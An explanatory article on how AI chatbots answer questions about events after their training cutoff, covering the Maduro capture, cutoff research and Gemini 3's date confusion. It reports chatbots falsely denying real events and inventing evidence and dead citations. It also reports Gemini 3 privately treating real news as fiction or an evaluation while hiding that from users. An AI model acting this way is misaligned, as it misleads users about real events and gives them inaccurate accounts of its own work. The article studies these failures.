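# Checking what AI systems say about very recent events and unpublished material

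## What makes an event too recent to check

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, programs that generate text from patterns in the text their developers trained them on. People ask them about wars, elections and court rulings that are a day or an hour old, and about unpublished documents. These answers are hard to check. People usually check a factual claim against a record, and a very recent event has no settled record. The event is also missing from the model's training data, because training ended before it happened. The missing record and the missing training data have different causes and remedies, though people often treat them as one problem.

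### What the model has and what the checker has

Developers build a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of text in an enormous collection, and each error leads to small changes in its weights, the numbers that determine its output. Anthropic describes the collection for one of its models, Claude Sonnet 5.5, as a mix of public internet text, public and private datasets, and other sources such as synthetic data from other models. Post-training then turns the result into a usable assistant, after which the weights stay fixed. The model's unaided statements about the world come from traces of the pretraining text, and the model contains no dated list of facts that someone could update when the news changes.

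A model's knowledge cutoff is the date its training data ends. Developers publish one for most models. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives August 2023 for Claude Opus 3, August 2025 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and January 2026 for Claude Fable 5. Models are released after their cutoff, so even a new model has no training data on the latest events. Claude Fable 5 went on sale on 9 June 2026, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, more than four months after its training data ended.

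A fresh event for a given model is one that happened after that model's cutoff. On 3 January 2026, US forces captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela. The capture was a fresh event for every model in use that day, but it is not one for GPT-6 Astra, because OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives that model's cutoff as 30 April 2026.

Retrieval gives a model newer text without retraining it. The chatbot's software sends a query to a search engine or document store and copies passages from the results into the model's input, next to the user's question. The model then writes its answer from both. Its weights don't change, so if the same person asks again the next day and no search runs, the model has only its training data to draw on. A chatbot with a 2024 cutoff can therefore give a good account of this morning's news or a badly outdated one, depending on whether a search ran and what it found.

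The person checking an AI's answer also depends on text. Ground truth is the answer against which a checker scores a claim, and the checker can look for it in a reference corpus, a body of text that people accept as a standard for checking claims, such as an encyclopedia or an archive of fact checks. This works for the claim that Maduro became president in 2013, but it can give the wrong result for a recent event. Any encyclopedia saved on 2 January 2026 lists Maduro as the sitting president. A checker who relied on that copy the next morning would have passed the chatbots that denied his capture and failed the ones that reported it, because the encyclopedia, like the models behind the denials, was out of date.

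### Four dates, four cases

Four dates matter for any event: when it happens (E), when someone first reports it publicly (R), when the facts settle, meaning that reliable accounts agree and have stopped changing (S), and the model's knowledge cutoff (C). Normally E comes first, then R, then S, but C can fall anywhere in that sequence.

The attack in Venezuela began at about 2am local time, and President Trump announced Maduro's capture on Truth Social at 4:21am US Eastern time, according to the *Columbia Journalism Review*'s *When to Publish News of War* (2026). The settling date, S, is harder to pin down, because different facts about the raid settled at different times. By that night Maduro was in custody in New York, which ended any doubt about his capture. It took longer to become clear who now governed Venezuela. At his press conference on 3 January, Trump indicated that Maduro's deputy,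 Delcy Rodríguez, had already been sworn in as interim president (Michigan Public, 2026), but she took the oath on 5 January. The death toll kept changing after that. It therefore makes more sense to give a settling date to each claim about an event than to the event as a whole.

Add the moment of the question, Q, and four cases follow.

| Case | Order of dates | Who has the answer |
|---|---|---|
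| Settled but after the cutoff | C before E, and S before Q | Anyone who looks it up |
| Reported but unsettled | R before Q, and Q before S | Perhaps the participants; the public has partial or conflicting reports |
| Real but unpublished | E before Q, and Q before R | The people involved and whoever they told |
| Not yet happened | Q before E | Nobody |

The launch of Claude Fable 5 is settled, and its date and prices are on the developer's website. But the launch happened months after Claude Fable 5's own training cutoff.

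Reports conflicted about where Rodríguez was on 3 January. The Reuters dispatch *Venezuela vice president Rodriguez in Russia, four sources say* (Parraga, Kinosian and Pons, 2026) placed her in Russia, while other reports placed her in Caracas. Even a chatbot with flawless search could have done no better that morning than report both versions and their sources.

The order for the raid is an example of a real event that had not yet been published. Trump gave it at 10:46pm Eastern time on 2 January, more than two hours before the first explosions. The *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* learned of the mission shortly before it started and held the story to avoid endangering troops, according to a report by the news site Semafor that CJR summarises. Semafor relied on two anonymous sources, so this detail is not certain. If it is right, some journalists briefly had true information that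 no search engine could have returned. An unreleased laboratory result or a confidential contract can stay unpublished for years.

The winner of Venezuela's next presidential election belongs to the last case. Any answer is a forecast, however much the chatbot reads first.

If a model's training cutoff falls after the first reports of an event but before the facts are settled, its training data contains the early version of the story and none of the corrections. The model can then answer questions about the event, but it may repeat the errors in the first reports.

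In the first of the four cases, the facts have settled and only the model lacks them, so a working search will supply them. When the facts have not settled, a search returns only what has been reported so far, and a good answer has to keep the uncertainty in those reports. For an unpublished event, the model should say that no public source confirms it, which is a much weaker claim than that it did not happen.

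A model's training data contains nothing about events after its cutoff, nor about a hoax someone invented this morning, so it cannot show whether a report of such an event is true. For older events, missing coverage is evidence. If the United States had seized a foreign president in 2019, text from the following years would mention it often, and a model that found no trace could reasonably reject the story. The model cannot reject a story about an event after the cutoff on the same grounds.

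### Wired's questions about Maduro

Within hours of the raid, the magazine *Wired* asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity, an AI search service, why it had happened. By then, Trump had announced the capture, and Rodríguez had said that the location of Maduro and his wife was unknown and had demanded proof of life (AP, *Venezuelan Vice President Delcy Rodriguez says location of Maduro, wife, is unknown*, 2026). The two hostile governments agreed that Maduro was gone but disagreed about nearly everything else.

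CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) quotes a ChatGPT reply that began, "That didn't happen." ChatGPT then stated that there had been no invasion and no capture. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of language models, reports in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news* that it also offered reasons the user might be confused, including "sensational headlines" and "social media misinformation". Marcus had heard from *Wired*'s executive editor, Brian Barrett, that morning.

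Perplexity's answer, similar in tone, described the premise of the question as "not supported by credible reporting or official records", stated that Maduro remained president "as of late 2025", and suggested that any sensational claims probably came from misinformation or hypothetical scenarios. CJR calls this technically accurate because of the date, but that seems too generous, since the date covers only the clause about who was president. The answer also said without qualification that no invasion had led to Maduro's capture, which was false when the user read it.

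Marcus writes that neither Claude nor Google's Gemini got the news wrong. The raid was too recent to be in any model's training data, so a correct account had to draw on outside text, which a consumer chatbot ordinarily gets through a web search. The denials from ChatGPT and Perplexity contain nothing published that morning. We cannot tell from their wording alone whether the two chatbots ran no search or ran one and didn't use the results.

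*Wired* called the wrong answers "expected behavior" and attributed them to the knowledge cutoff, which for the version of ChatGPT it used was September 2024, about fifteen months before the raid. The cutoff explains why the model lacked the information, but not why two of the four products answered correctly, since all four ran on models whose training had ended before 3 January. CJR makes a related objection, noting that ChatGPT answered the same question correctly when the Tow Center, a research centre at Columbia University, tried it two days later. Perplexity spokesperson Jesse Dwyer gave *Wired* a different reason, saying the system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and therefore used less computation to answer it.

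Marcus blames the error on the design of language models. He argues that they are tied to the time of their training and that companies patch individual failures by hand as they come to light. When he tried ChatGPT himself a couple of hours later, the error was gone, and he concluded that the company had patched it. He may have been right, but he would have seen the same result if ChatGPT had run a search the second time.

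A smaller test produced another mixed result. For Republic World's *How AI Has Skewed Narrative of Venezuelan President Nicolas Maduro’s Capture* (2026), published on 5 January, a journalist at the Indian outlet asked four chatbots whether Trump had captured Maduro. Gemini, Perplexity and xAI's Grok confirmed it and cited sources. ChatGPT drew on news articles but still presented the capture as speculative. In reply to a later question, it said that Trump was not the sitting US president. The training cutoff is a poor explanation for that error, because Trump had returned to office in January 2025 and the article gives 31 August 2025 as the end of the training data for GPT-5.2, then OpenAI's latest model.

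Soon after Trump announced Maduro's capture on 3 January, pictures of Maduro under escort by US agents spread online. The European Broadcasting Union's fact-checkers found the signature of Google's image generator in them. Their report, *Photos of Nicolás Maduro's capture by U.S. forces are AI-generated*, rates the photographs false but treats the capture as confirmed. Later that day, Trump posted the first official image, which showed Maduro in a grey tracksuit on a US warship. ChatGPT's warning about misinformation on social media would have been good advice about the photographs, but it was wrong as a reason to reject the event. A user could not tell from the reply that it was based on old data.

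### How many people get news from chatbots

Ten per cent of people use AI chatbots for news each week, up from 7% in 2025, according to an annual survey of almost 100,000 people in 48 markets by the Reuters Institute at Oxford (*Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news*, 2026). The share is 17% among the youngest respondents and 5% among the oldest. Only 1% of all respondents call AI their main source of news.

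Much of this use has little to do with breaking news. The most common activity is asking a follow-up question (42% of users), while 35% use chatbots to get the latest news. Multiplying the 35% by the weekly figure suggests that three or four people in a hundred ask a chatbot the kind of question *Wired* asked. This estimate is rough because the two figures cover slightly different sets of countries.

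Figures for the United States vary by pollster. Pew Research Center's *Relatively few Americans are getting news from AI chatbots like ChatGPT* reports that, in an August 2025 survey, 9% of adults said they get news from chatbots often or sometimes and 75% said they never do. Verasight's *AI chatbots are rarely used as a daily news source* (2026), from July, puts those shares at 19% and 61%. The two firms ran separate surveys, so the difference doesn't show that use doubled within a year. Press Gazette reports, citing Reuters Institute data, that use for news is not rising in the US or the UK.

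Outright failures like those of 3 January are also not typical. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) describes a February 2026 test of six chatbots on multiple-choice questions drawn from the same day's BBC reporting. The best system got 95.6% right, but accuracy fell by 16 to 17 percentage points when the chatbots had to answer in their own words.

The people most exposed to the remaining errors are also the most likely to trust chatbots. The Reuters Institute found that 44% of chatbot users trust news from chatbots, compared with 17% of non-users. In the 27 markets where it asked about clicking through, 9% of respondents used chatbots for news and 4% said they always or often went on to the original source, which is fewer than half of those users. A third of users ask a chatbot to judge whether a news source is reliable. On the morning of 3 January, a user who pasted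 in a true report of the raid and received the reply Perplexity gave *Wired* would have trusted the report less.

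## Where a model's knowledge ends and whether the model can tell

Tests show that a model's knowledge declines gradually over months or years, rather than stopping at a cutoff date such as January 2026. The decline starts earlier for some subjects than for others. Tests also show that the date a chatbot gives when someone asks about its cutoff can be wrong by years. This matters for questions about recent events, because a chatbot needs an estimate of where its knowledge ends to decide when to search and when to express uncertainty.

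### Four different dates

The **published cutoff** is the date the developer announces, and some models have two. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5*, a page for software developers, gives July 2025 as the end of that model's training data but February 2025 as its "reliable knowledge cutoff". *Claude Fable 5.1* defines the reliable cutoff as the date through which a model's knowledge is "most extensive and reliable". Anthropic's help page for the general public gives only the July date for Haiku 4.5, so its readers would expect good answers about May 2025, three months past the reliable date. For Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, both dates are June 2026.

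The **effective cutoff** is the date at which a model's measured knowledge of dated facts actually fades. Researchers find it by testing the model.

The **self-reported cutoff** is the date a model gives when someone asks for its cutoff. A model can't look up the last date in its training data, so its answer depends on what the training text contained about chatbots and their cutoffs, or on a date the developer supplies. Many developers supply this date in a system prompt, the instructions that the software places before every conversation. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives the model's cutoff as the end of May 2026 and has a slot for the current date.

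The **assumed year** is the year a model treats as the present. A model could report its cutoff correctly and still write as though no time had passed since then.

### Why knowledge fades unevenly

Cheng and Marone's group at Johns Hopkins University introduced the idea of an effective cutoff. Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, defined it for one source at a time, such as Wikipedia, as the date of the version that best matches the model. They collected monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles from April 2016 to April 2023 and measured each model's perplexity on them. Perplexity shows how badly a model predicts a text. For a text of N tokens (words or pieces of words), it is

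perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ log p(token | earlier tokens) )

where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was, on average, as unsure as if it had been choosing among ten equally likely tokens. The month whose versions had the lowest average perplexity was the effective cutoff for Wikipedia.

The Pile, a public training dataset, contains a March 2020 copy of Wikipedia repeated three times. As expected, models trained on it had their lowest perplexity on Wikipedia versions from that month. RedPajama's training data included a Wikipedia copy from March 2023, but the model best matched versions from mid-2019.

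RedPajama's training data was public, so the researchers could look for the cause. More than 80% of the Wikipedia documents in it were versions from before 2023, some dating back to 2016. Most of these pre-2023 versions came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use. A crawl made in 2023 also collects old copies of articles that are still online.

Developers run deduplication software to remove repeated text, but it missed many of these copies because they differed slightly, for instance in spacing or citation numbers. Successful deduplication can also make a model's knowledge older. Deduplicating the Pile removed the extra copies of the March 2020 Wikipedia, and a model trained on the deduplicated version had an earlier effective cutoff.

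These findings come from open models that are now old and small. Marone says in *Tracing knowledge cutoffs* (Allen Institute for AI, 2025) that the team tried the same methods on closed models but couldn't verify the results. Outsiders therefore don't know how far the same faults affect current commercial models.

Even perfectly cleaned data would contain less about recent months than about earlier ones, because people keep writing about an event for years, in follow-up reports, court records, encyclopedia entries and passing mentions. A dataset that ends in July may hold three years of writing about an event from 2022 but only a few weeks of writing about one from June. This probably explains the five months between Haiku 4.5's two dates, although Anthropic gives no reason for the gap.

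The programmer Simon Willison noticed that the system prompt for Claude 4.6 stated that Donald Trump was president and had been inaugurated on 20 January 2025. Willison said that without that line the model would deny that Trump was president, because of its cutoff and older text about Trump's false claim to have won the 2020 election. The training data for the 4.6 models ran to August 2025, seven months after the inauguration. Anthropic dropped the line for Claude 4.7, which has a reliable cutoff of January 2026.

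Training a model in several stages can also produce more than one knowledge boundary. OLMo2, an open model from the Allen Institute, is trained first on general web text and then on a smaller, higher-quality selection. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) estimated the year the model treats as current from its verb tenses. For the smaller version of OLMo2, the estimate was 2021 after the first stage and 2023 after the second.

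### Measuring the boundary with news questions

Measuring perplexity requires access to a model's probabilities, which commercial developers often withhold. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) used ordinary questions instead. They selected 1,713 questions, about seven a week, from about 80,000 news items published between 2021 and 2025. Each question had an answer that nobody could have reliably known before the news broke, such as the date of an actor's death. They told each model not to speculate and to write "I don't know" if it didn't know. A second model scored the answers from 0 to 2, and its scores closely matched those of two human annotators on a sample of 500. An algorithm then looked for dates when the average score dropped.

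The table compares these dates with the developers' figures and with what the models output when the researchers asked for their cutoff.

| Model | Published | Self-reported | Drops found by Pęzik and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | December 2023 | December 2023 | February and September 2023 |
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | October or November 2023 | November 2024 and January 2025 |
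| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023 and December 2024 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |

Claude Sonnet 4 has two partial cutoffs. Its average score was 1.25 until February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 afterwards. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that Anthropic may have trained the model on data up to early 2023 and then added a more limited selection of later text. But about a dozen models in their results show a drop in February 2023, including models from Google, Meta, Amazon and Mistral, and it seems unlikely that so many companies ended a training stage in the same month. A shared factor, such as the public web text or the questions themselves, may be a better explanation.

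GPT-OSS-120B's self-reported knowledge cutoff was September 2021, about two years before its measured cutoff and almost three years before its published one. September 2021 is also the published cutoff of GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model. GPT-OSS-120B may have repeated a date that was common in text about earlier chatbots.

The models also differed in how often they abstained, or declined to answer. On questions about events after their last measured drop, the abstention rate ran from 13% for the small Gemma 3 4B to 99% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gemma 3 4B attempted most of these questions despite having little chance of answering them correctly and being instructed not to speculate. A high rate creates a different problem for the researchers, because a model trained to decline all questions about events after a certain date scores zero on them even if its training data covered some of the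 answers.

### What models know and what they claim to know

A model whose knowledge has no clean cutoff might still be able to tell which facts it knows. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* with FinDendro, a set of 2,226 dated facts about the US economy from January 1999 to September 2026. It contains 1,353 monthly economic figures, such as inflation and exchange rates, 540 month-end share prices and 333 Federal Reserve interest-rate outcomes. They built it for people who test AI forecasting on past events, where a model that already knows the outcome looks like a good forecaster. They used the economic figures as first published, because agencies often revise them.

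Each fact went into three tasks, all without web access. Take US inflation in June 2023, which was 3.0%.

1. In the value task, the model chose between 3.0%, 3.4%, 3.2% and 2.8%.
2. In the value-and-claim task, each figure appeared twice, once with a statement of knowing it and once with an admission of guessing. The researchers worded this task in two ways, asking the model either to recall the figure or to predict it.
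3. In the dated-prediction task, the model got the prediction wording again, with an instruction to assume that the date was 31 May 2023 and to answer as it would have on that day.

A model can get many such questions right without knowing the answer. Economic figures often change little from month to month, and for 47% of the numerical facts, picking the option closest to the previous month's value gave the right answer. Qian and colleagues left those facts out when they measured knowledge. The Federal Reserve kept its rate unchanged in 78% of months, so for questions about its decisions, the researchers averaged the separate accuracies for rises, cuts and no change. A model that always answers "unchanged" then scores only one third. These controls left 1,340 facts, on which guessing would score about 27%.

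GPT-5 got 76% of the controlled facts right but claimed to know only 38% of all 2,226 facts. These percentages cover different sets of facts, but the published breakdown allows a fairer comparison. GPT-5 disclaimed knowledge of 46% of the 1,109 controlled facts from before its measured boundary and all 231 from after it, so it claimed to know about 45% of the controlled facts. Some of its correct answers must also have been lucky guesses. If it knew a share *k* of the answers and guessed the rest at the chance rate of 27%, then *k* + 0.27(1 − *k*) = 0.76, which makes *k* about 67%. The gap between 67% and 45% is smaller than the gap between 76% and 38%, but still large.

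Most of the gap came from precise figures. GPT-5 chose the right share price 59% of the time but claimed to know only 5% of the prices. For Intel's closing price in January 2021, it chose an option that disclaimed knowledge but guessed $55.51, which was the correct price. The multiple-choice format may explain part of this, because a model can recognise a number among four options without being able to recall it unaided. "I do not know" may also be a reasonable choice for a model that is fairly sure but not certain.

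GPT-5's claims about what it knew were informative. It was right on 95% of the facts it claimed to know and 61% of those it said it didn't know. Some other models overstated their knowledge rather than understating it. Two small Qwen models claimed to know about 70% of the facts but scored 36% to 37% on the controlled ones, not far above chance.

Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy fell to chance on questions about periods after mid-2021, although Meta gives its cutoff as December 2023, and the model still claimed knowledge of periods up to early 2023. Pęzik and colleagues had found that the same model could answer many questions about news up to September 2023. Both results can be right because a celebrity's death appears in far more articles than the average yen exchange rate for a given month, so the two kinds of fact can have effective cutoffs more than two years apart. The exact quarter also depends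 on the threshold the researchers choose. A looser threshold widened the gap between the end of GPT-4o's knowledge and the end of its claims to knowledge from one quarter to six.

When GPT-5 was instructed to answer as of a past date, its claims to know the outcome fell from 39% to 1%, but its accuracy barely changed, going from 76% to 75%. It now presented the outcomes it picked as predictions. Llama-3.3-70B's claims fell from 63% to zero, also with no change in accuracy, while DeepSeek-V3.2's claims rose slightly after the same instruction.

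Other researchers have tried to make models set aside later knowledge. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) reports that prompts imposing an earlier cutoff have both potential and limits. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) proposes having the model restate the cutoff, or recall a relevant fact and its date, before it answers. These prompts affect which facts a model uses, but the later facts stay in its weights. With *HindsightBench* (Jia, 2026), a tester can check for those facts from outside the model by giving it the same decision task with the date shown, hidden or replaced by another historical date, and comparing the answers.

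### Which year the model takes it to be

A model needs to know both its cutoff and the present date to work out how stale an answer might be. Van Adrichem's group at Stanford University used two methods to measure what year a model assumes it is, and the methods gave different results when the group tried to change that assumption.

The first measure used verb tense. The researchers gave a model the words "In 1960 there", varied the year, and recorded the probability of each possible next word. The likely next word is "was" for 1960 and "will" for a year far in the future. The implied current year is the first year for which "is", "are" and "will" are together more probable than "was" and "were". Across 13 models that had only been pretrained, this year was on average 0.85 years from the end of the training data. The gap was 2.71 years for the perplexity method, but Cheng and colleagues were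 using that method to find which version of a source a model reflects, and that version can be much older than the end of the training data.

The second measure was the model's answer to a direct request, such as one for a story that starts with the current year. Models that had only been pretrained gave inconsistent answers. The smaller OLMo2's answers to ten different prompts had a standard deviation of 15 years. After fine-tuning on example conversations, the first part of post-training, it answered 2023 every time. When van Adrichem and colleagues added 200 to every year in those conversations, the model gave the current year as 2223, but its verb tenses still implied 2022.

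The two answers also seem to come from different processes inside the model. In the tense task, the researchers found that a small part of the model's internal activity, where it processes the digits of the year, controlled the choice of verb. When they replaced that activity with activity from a different year, the tense changed to match. They found no such place for the direct question. The parts that mattered varied with the wording, and the most influential position was often the first word of the prompt, even when that word had nothing to do with time.

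This helps explain the results when they put "The current year is" and a target year into the system prompt. They tried 351 targets, from 1900 to 2250, on a version of the smaller OLMo2 that they had fine-tuned with such prompts. The year the model stated matched the target 94.6% of the time, but the year implied by tense matched 1.7% of the time. To state the year, the model only has to copy it from the prompt, as it was trained to do in fine-tuning. The link between "2015" and "was" comes from a vast number of sentences in pretraining, and the prompt doesn't change it.

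The 1.7% may not apply to everyday use, where a chatbot has to move its assumed year by only one or two, because most of the study's targets were decades or centuries away. The study also used small open models, none with more than 27 billion parameters, and the two models of that size gave different results. Qwen3.5-27B stated the right year every time and used the matching tense for 53% of the targets, while Gemma 3 27B used the matching tense for only about 26%. The study therefore doesn't settle whether the split is weaker in bigger models. A chatbot could still give today's date correctly and then describe the world as it was at the end of its training.

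### Letting the model decide when to doubt itself

These results bear on the common-sense argument that a model can indicate when it is out of date, and so should be left to decide when to doubt itself. This would save searches and spare users needless warnings. For it to work, the model must have the correct cutoff and current date, recognise which questions fall outside its knowledge, and respond sensibly to its doubt.

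Self-reported cutoffs are often wrong, but a developer can fix that by putting the cutoff date in the system prompt, as Anthropic does. The harder problem is that no single date is correct for every subject. Llama-3.3-70B's self-reported cutoff matched its published one, but anyone who relied on that date for exchange rates would have been misled about two and a half years of data.

Developers can supply today's date in the same way. The model then usually states the date correctly, though Google's Gemini 3 once rejected the date it was given. The rest of an answer is less certain to reflect the supplied date, given the Stanford results.

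The best evidence for the argument is how often models recognize questions about later events. When asked about facts after its measured knowledge boundary, GPT-5 disclaimed knowledge every time, GPT-4o 97% of the time, DeepSeek-V3.2 96% and Llama-3.3-70B 78%. But every FinDendro question names a month and year, which are easy to compare with a cutoff. People usually ask undated questions, such as who runs a country or whether a test result is safe.

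Pęzik and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 70B indirectly whether a blood lead level of 15 micrograms per decilitre in factory workers required action. The model cited older, less protective US standards without any sign of uncertainty and didn't mention that this level had become the EU's limit in February 2024. A rule that has changed since the cutoff looks the same in the training data as one that is still in force, so nothing in the data indicated that the answer was out of date.

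Asking a model in advance how it would behave in such cases doesn't help much either. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked 12 models to predict their own behaviour in nine evaluations, such as how often they would drop a correct answer when a user pushed back. When the models were given only a description of the situation, their predictions had a correlation of 0.04 with their actual behaviour. The correlation rose to 0.24 when they saw the exact test questions, but questions about "capable AI agents in general" did just as well, at 0.28. Frontier models were no better at identifying their own tendencies. None of the nine evaluations dealt with knowledge cutoffs, so this evidence is indirect, but it is a reason to distrust a model's assurance that it would flag outdated information.

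A model can give some sign that it lacks the relevant knowledge and still respond badly. On the morning of Maduro's capture, ChatGPT had no training data on the raid and treated the user's report of it as mistaken. Anthropic tries to prevent this with a prompt instructing Claude Opus 5 to neither confirm nor deny claims about events after its training data ends if it can't check them without a search. The same prompt describes the temporary suspension of two Claude models in June 2026 and says Claude should not deny it happened. Anthropic apparently didn't want to rely on the general instruction alone for that event.

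Wrongly claiming to have a fact does more harm than wrongly disclaiming it. If GPT-5 disclaims a fact it could have given, a person asking about the news loses a few seconds to a search, whereas a small Qwen model that claims a fact it doesn't have gives that person a wrong answer with no warning. So it makes sense to search whenever a model's answer expresses doubt, but not to skip the search because it expresses none. For questions about officeholders, prices, laws or death tolls, a developer can have the software search every time, regardless of the model's stated confidence.

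## Denying, inventing and treating the news as fiction

A model that runs a search for every question about current affairs can still dismiss the recent reports it finds. Soon after Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, users found that its reasoning often treated real search results as satire, a test or a story set in the future. Other models deny recent events outright or invent details about them. These errors can have different causes, and reducing one error can make another more common.

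### Three wrong responses

Suppose someone asks why US forces captured Nicolás Maduro, and the model's training data ends in 2024.

The model might describe a firefight at an airport and give a death toll, with no source for either. This is confabulation, in which a model invents a fluent, specific answer about something it doesn't know. Some models do it far more than others. On AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, Gemini 3 Pro answered 53% of the questions correctly. When it didn't answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer instead of declining 88% of the time, according to *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine*, a launch-week review. The figure for Claude 4.5 Haiku was 26%. These numbers describe a general tendency to guess, since the test isn't about recent news.

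The model might instead reply, as ChatGPT did to *Wired*, that the capture didn't happen. A false denial is a statement that a real event did not happen, made because the event is missing from the training data. "I have no record of this, and it may have happened after my training ended" is not a false denial, because it leaves open whether the capture happened.

A model can also treat the reports as fiction, such as a hypothetical or a test, even if it repeats them accurately. This is the hardest of the three errors to notice because the doubt may appear only in the reasoning text that many models generate before an answer. A user has to open that text to see it.

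All three differ from a stale answer, such as "Maduro is the president of Venezuela". That was true when the training text was written, and adding "as of 2024" makes it true again. Adding a date doesn't make a denial true, as with Perplexity's reply to *Wired*.

### Gemini 3 and the year 2025

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, tried Gemini 3 on 17 November 2025, the day before its release, and told it the date. The model rejected the date and accused him of trying to trick it. When he gave it news articles, images and Google search results, it called them AI-generated fakes and listed the "dead giveaways" in the pictures, according to BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued*. The pictures were real, so the model had invented evidence for a false denial.

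Karpathy had left the search tool off. When he turned it on, the model found the news and replied, "My internal clock was wrong." The headlines were the same as before, but they now came from the model's own search, whose results are harder for a user to forge than a pasted article.

Karpathy also wrote that he had probably received an earlier version with a "stale system prompt", so the model's instructions may have contained an old date or none. His exchange is therefore weak evidence about the product that went on sale.

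Alice Blair's experience is better evidence, because the released model's system prompt gave the correct date, 18 November 2025. Blair asked Gemini 3 to edit her newsletter about AI. *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine* reports that, in its reasoning, the model described the newsletter as "a purely fictional scenario with 2025 as the date" and treated GPT-5, a real OpenAI model, as imaginary. It then returned the edits with no hint that it had treated her reporting as fiction.

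In a post on the forum LessWrong, Blair called the pattern "evaluation paranoia". When she asked the model for probabilities, it often gave a chance above 99% that it was in a simulated environment. During a casual coding task that needed no search, it gave a 10% to 65% chance that it was in an evaluation. Models' descriptions of themselves are unreliable, so these figures are evidence of little beyond how readily the model produced the idea.

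The behaviour was still there three months later. Jeff Kaufman's *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* (12 February 2026) compares the model's answers with its reasoning. Asked who leads the US Department of War, Gemini 3 correctly named Pete Hegseth. In its reasoning, however, it had flagged the news results as suspicious because they referred to a second Trump term: "That screams alternate reality or satire to me."

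When asked about the vice president hosting a talk show, the model produced reasoning that described the search results as "almost certainly simulated". The reasoning cited the date in the prompt as further support, although that date should have prevented the error. When Kaufman asked about the most surprising events of 2026, the reasoning included a plan for a "future forecast" framed as "current news", which a reader would have no way to tell from a report.

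Kaufman found that the model nearly always reached a reasonable answer, and that the main problem was wasted time and computation. Other users had worse results. In *Gemini Pro in Antigravity thinks 2026 is in the future*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a user describes asking Gemini to convert a website to another format. Gemini offered to add references for statements about a war, and every link it supplied was dead. It then wrote that it had treated 2026 as the future. It seems to have made up articles because it had no real ones for a date it treated as imaginary.

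Google's previous generation of models, before Gemini 3, did this too. In *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, a user found that the model attributed the date April 2025 to a faulty clock in the user's computer.

### Why a model rejects the date

The simplest explanation is that Gemini 3's training text was written before late 2025, so almost every passage set in that period was a plan, a forecast or a story. A model that has learned this pattern will tend to treat new passages with such dates the same way. This fits the examples, nearly all of which involved a recent date or event. But every model's training ends before its release, so this doesn't explain why some models reject the date much more than others.

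Google DeepMind researchers studied date confusion in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail*, published in June 2026. They defined it as a model expressing doubt that it really is 2026, and measured it with 800 requests to summarise documents dated 2026. They then looked for its source in supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to imitate example answers, often written by another model called the teacher.

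The team fine-tuned several copies of the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash base model on the same 10,000 prompts from the training data of the Allen Institute's Olmo. Only the example answers differed. Copies that learned from answers by Gemini 3.1 Pro showed date confusion. The confusion did not persist in copies that learned from Olmo's original example answers, or from answers by the Chinese models Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1.

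All the copies were pretrained on the same text, so that text can't be the whole cause. It may still be necessary, since the teacher must have acquired the habit somewhere. Olmo didn't show the behaviour after its own fine-tuning, so the finding undercuts the view, common in coverage such as Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*, that Karpathy's exchange illustrated a general limitation of language models.

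The team also tried to remove the date confusion. Either Gemini's answer or Olmo's mentioned a date for 734 of the 10,000 prompts. Using Gemini's answers for only those prompts was enough to cause the confusion, and using Olmo's for only those prompts was enough to prevent it. Deleting the 734 prompts had almost no effect, apparently because milder forms of the confusion remained in Gemini's other answers. Developers who want a model to accept the current date therefore need to train it on good examples, not just remove bad ones.

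Blair suggested instead that Google had trained the model too much on test-like tasks using reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well. A model that assumes it is in a test might score better on tests, in which case nobody at Google would have had a reason to remove the assumption.

Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* offers evidence against the idea that reinforcement learning directly makes models more aware of being evaluated. The researchers gave the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash only supervised fine-tuning, then compared them with the released versions, which had also gone through reinforcement learning. The two groups scored similarly, including on how often they showed awareness of being evaluated. Reinforcement learning could still have had an indirect effect, by shaping an earlier model whose answers went into the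 fine-tuning data.

The fine-tuning experiment also gives a reason to treat doubts about the date separately from suspicion of a test. For 2,327 of the 10,000 prompts, at least one of the two answers mentioned a possible simulation. Swapping the answers to those prompts changed date confusion no more than expected for that number of prompts. The doubts and the suspicion often appear in the same reasoning, but one may not cause the other.

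A related suspicion is that the model overfitted, meaning it learned its practice tests too closely and now treats everything as one of them. People who suspect this point out that Gemini 3 can reproduce a canary string, a code that test creators put in their files so that developers can leave those files out of training. But the string also appears on ordinary web pages that discuss it, and Dave Orr confirmed that Google filters its data by searching for the contents of tests, not for the string. So the model could have learned the string without having seen the tests.

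A commenter on *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* guessed that the disbelief might be a side effect of protecting the model against prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text the model reads and often depends on misleading the model about its situation. This explanation would fit the accusations against Karpathy, but no experiment supports it.

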